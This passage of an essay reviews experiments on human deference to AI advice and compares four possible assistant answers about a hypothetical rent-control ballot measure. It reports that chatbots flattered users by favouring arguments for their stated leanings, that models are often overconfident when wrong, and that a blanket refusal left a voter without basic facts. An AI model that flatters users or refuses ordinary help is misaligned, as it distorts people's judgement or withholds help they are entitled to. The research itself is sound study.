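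Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about the same small difference. In interviews, some people took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer for her.

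Measures that reduce reliance on an AI may reduce it even when the AI is right. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, some had uncertain words highlighted, and some gave guidance but left people to work out the answer. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people judge when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly found that splitting an AI's advice into parts changed how often people followed it but did not change how well they told good advice from bad.

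An assistant discussing Measure R can reasonably state its uncertainty about a forecast, such as how many landlords would stop renting. But it makes no sense for it to attach a figure to its recommendation, because saying it is "70% confident" that the voter should vote yes presents a choice between values as if it were an estimate.

### Making users think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

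The kind of question users are asked also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging the AI's draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question was less effective. Combining the two questions brought no further benefit.

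In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote about the four-day working week. One group's chatbot would discuss the subject but not write any text until the user's essay contained a position and an argument for it. AI-written text made up 27% of the final essays in this group, compared with 47% in a group whose chatbot would write from the start. But the share was 25% in a third group, whose chatbot began writing after a similar delay whatever the user had written. Forming a position may therefore have mattered less than the wait. Both delayed chatbots also had instructions to teach, which could explain the lower shares just as well.

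The order in which people see information can have a similar effect. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real Amazon products with customer reviews and AI summaries, some of which the researchers had altered. The summaries influenced people more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

An assistant that asks for the user's opinion may simply agree with it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, including investments, charitable giving and support for public policies. Everyone first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it.

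Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push those choices further apart. When the chatbot had instructions to be more sycophantic, the gap between arguments for and against the user's leaning rose to 59 points and the choices converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users picked up useful information and discounted some of the flattery.

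This result is more reassuring than the one from Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which a chatbot's agreement kept people from finding the rule. But everyone in the newer experiment stated a leaning, including those without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether doing so protected them.

An assistant could ask the voter what matters to her in the decision instead of which way she is leaning. If she answers "I want people to be able to stay in their neighbourhood", the assistant has less of a position to flatter than if she says "I'm leaning yes". None of these experiments compared the two questions. The closest real example is the voting advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025). Its users liked being able to ask about anything but disagreed on whether it opened up new perspectives or reinforced their existing opinions.

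### Presenting several positions

An assistant can also give the best arguments on each side without giving a verdict. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The balanced answers gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

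Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer in two steps. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval of the two sides, from 0 to 1. The first step discards any answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the answers that remain, the neutral one has the smallest value of

|*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Their averages across all the issues show why the first step is necessary:

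| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers were as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. The balanced answer was the most neutral by this definition on 12 of the 20 issues.

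However, a voter might approve of a two-sided answer about Measure R and still adopt whichever side the assistant presented more skilfully, rather than decide independently. The study did not measure what people decided. Giving each side a paragraph of equal length can also make unequal evidence look equal, or leave out a third option such as rent subsidies.

Some evidence suggests that people defer less to AI advisers when the advisers disagree with one another. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who received advice from a panel of AI advisers were most likely to switch to the panel's answer when it was unanimous, and a single dissenter partly reduced the pressure to conform. Dissent did not reliably make their decisions more accurate, but accuracy does not apply to questions of value, where reducing conformity may be enough of a benefit.

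### Showing sources

Sources let users check an answer instead of trusting it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support an answer, as the physicians who used CORA found.

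How much links to sources help depends largely on whether people open them. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they checked chatbots' answers some of the time, and only 14 said they always did. A link to the text of Measure R would let the voter confirm in a minute which buildings it covers. A link to an economics paper would be much harder to use, and no link can show her what the assistant left out.

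### Labels and warnings

Companies can easily add labels to every answer, but the evidence that they reduce deference is poor. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation with an unlabelled chatbot and by 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as AI. Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

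*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested stronger wording in a study of 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a flattering chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic made it seem less objective but had little effect on how far people accepted its advice. People who saw the banner also felt just as well understood as those who didn't.

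Warnings work better when they reveal a motive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it intended to persuade them, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they were warned that it favoured the other party. Such warnings are little help with an honest assistant. It has no such motive, so a warning that claimed one would reduce voters' deference only by misleading them.

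### Sending the user to other advisers

An assistant could advise the voter to consult someone else before deciding. None of these experiments tested whether people follow such advice about politics, or whether it changes their vote. In the product study by Wang and colleagues, customer reviews changed people's opinions even after they had read the AI summary, which gives some hope that a second source can still matter. But the researchers showed participants the reviews, and in ordinary use few people click through from an AI summary to its sources.

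The choice of adviser also matters. For Measure R, a tenants' union and a landlords' association might be more useful than a second chatbot or a neutral expert, because each has a reason to look for weak points in the other's case and the voter knows which side each is on.

### Declining to answer

An assistant that refuses to recommend a vote gives the voter no recommendation to defer to, but the refusal may also affect how she treats its other answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For about half of the participants, the AI answered "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

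Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those whose AI had sometimes declined accepted this later advice, compared with 38% of those whose AI had always answered. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that the confident group found fewer recommendations less tiring. This group may also have thought that an adviser who knows when to keep quiet deserves more attention.

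All the advice in this experiment was sound, so following it did no harm. If the effect carries over to politics, though, an assistant that declines to recommend a candidate could seem scrupulous, and therefore more authoritative in everything else it says about the race. Voters might then check its factual claims less closely.

### Warnings and independent advice

A label under a chat window serves an AI company roughly as the solicitor's written confirmation served the bank in *Etridge*, by recording that the company warned the user. The experiments suggest that she will mostly carry on as before. A confidence score is slightly more useful because it concerns a particular answer, but it still gives her no information about what else she could do.

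The solicitor in *Inche Noriah* explained the deed correctly but knew too little about the donor's circumstances to advise her well. The voter could be in the donor's position if she lives in a ten-year-old building and mistakenly expects Measure R to limit her rent. An accurate summary of the arguments would not correct her mistake, but an adviser or assistant that asked about her building would.

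An assistant can't give independent advice about its own influence, but it can avoid creating the need for such advice by helping a voter reason without recommending a vote. If she forms a view before asking, she can also compare it with the answer. Forming a view first doesn't prove that she decided freely, just as Miss Allcard's careful thought before joining the sisterhood in *Allcard v Skinner* didn't prove that she had.

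### Objections

Making an assistant less authoritative could hurt the people who most need help, such as the less interested and less educated Germans who gained most from Gemini's recommendations. If an assistant refuses to help these voters, they may guess or stay at home. This is a strong objection to assistants that refuse to discuss the subject at all, but a weaker one to assistants that only decline to say how to vote. Even then, someone who wants to spend one minute on Measure R will get less help from being asked a question than from a plain "yes" or "no".

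Balance could also mislead people about settled facts. Stray and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. But most policies involve both. Training a model to win equal approval from each side might teach it to leave out accurate statements that one side dislikes. Stray and colleagues expect that having to satisfy opponents will instead encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this. Until someone does, it is safer to present several positions only on the parts of a question that are really in dispute.

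Doubt can also lead people to discard correct information, as it did in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. An assistant can reduce this risk by hedging only the claims that are doubtful. It has no reason to sound unsure about which buildings Measure R covers, for example. But it has to identify the doubtful claims first, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

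Users may simply prefer an assistant that decides for them or takes their side. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Balanced answers cost less than 10% of the approval that people gave to answers on their own side, on average, but 26% among conservatives on abortion.
- In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.
- People who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot built by Velez and colleagues were less willing to keep using it.
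- Claude's users, by contrast, gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

Lord Nicholls accepted that an adult may make an unwise decision for her own reasons, and a voter may reasonably decide not to spend her time studying rent control. Nobody would object if she asked a friend how to vote, but any lean in an assistant's judgement may reach millions of people. The assistant can still save her most of the work by telling her which vote fits her stated priorities.

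The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to decide which questions count as contested, and that decision is a use of authority. Stray and colleagues chose the issues that most divide Americans. But the public can be divided about something the evidence has settled, or united behind a policy that treats a minority badly. People also disagree about whether a question is contested. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

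If developers don't decide which questions count as contested or settled, that decision is left to the model. They can publish their criterion, as the makers of the Wahl-O-Mat publish their method, so that critics can find the cases it misclassifies. They can also apply it to single claims instead of whole topics. "Rent control" is too broad to call contested or settled, but the claim that a rent cap helps current tenants stay in their homes is specific enough to check against research.

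### Four answers about Measure R

Suppose research on similar laws clearly shows that they help current tenants stay in their homes and that some landlords respond by no longer renting. Suppose also that economists disagree about how much such laws discourage new building. The voter asks whether she should support the measure, and the assistant could give her a verdict:

> Vote no. Rent control sounds fair, but it stops developers from building, and the city needs more homes.

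This answer states a disputed effect as fact and omits the established benefit to tenants. It also puts the supply of homes ahead of tenants' security without leaving that choice to her. Correcting the facts or changing the verdict to "yes" would not fix this last problem.

The assistant could refuse:

> I can't help with decisions about how to vote. Please contact your local election office.

The values are still hers to weigh, but she has learned nothing, not even which buildings the cap would cover.

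A two-sided summary does better, but can still go wrong:

> Supporters say the cap would protect tenants from losing their homes. Opponents say landlords would stop renting out units. Experts disagree about whether rent control works.

This also leaves the value judgments to her. But it presents two established findings as the claims of rival camps, and suggests that experts disagree about everything when they disagree only about new building. She might reasonably conclude that nobody knows anything and vote on instinct.

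The assistant could instead start from her criteria:

> Measure R would cap yearly rent increases at 3%, but only in buildings more than 15 years old. Similar laws have helped tenants stay in their homes and led some landlords to stop renting. Economists disagree about how much these laws discourage new building. Do you rent, and if so, how old is your building? Do you care most about tenants being able to stay, newcomers being able to find a home, owners' freedom to set rents, or something else?

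This answer states the established facts firmly, expresses doubt only about the disputed point, and leaves the value judgment to her. If she replies that she rents in an old building but cares most about newcomers, the assistant could say that the cap would probably help her personally, but that her concern for newcomers is a reason to vote no because fewer flats would be available to rent. It could add that someone who put current tenants first would have a reason to vote yes.

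The voter could still defer too much. She takes the research on trust, the list of priorities may steer her towards those it names, and she may accept the conclusion without following the reasoning. An experiment could measure this by asking voters to rank their priorities, then giving each voter one of the four answers at random. If the verdict led people with opposite priorities to vote the same way, they would be following the assistant's values. If the last answer worked as intended, their votes would differ according to their priorities.
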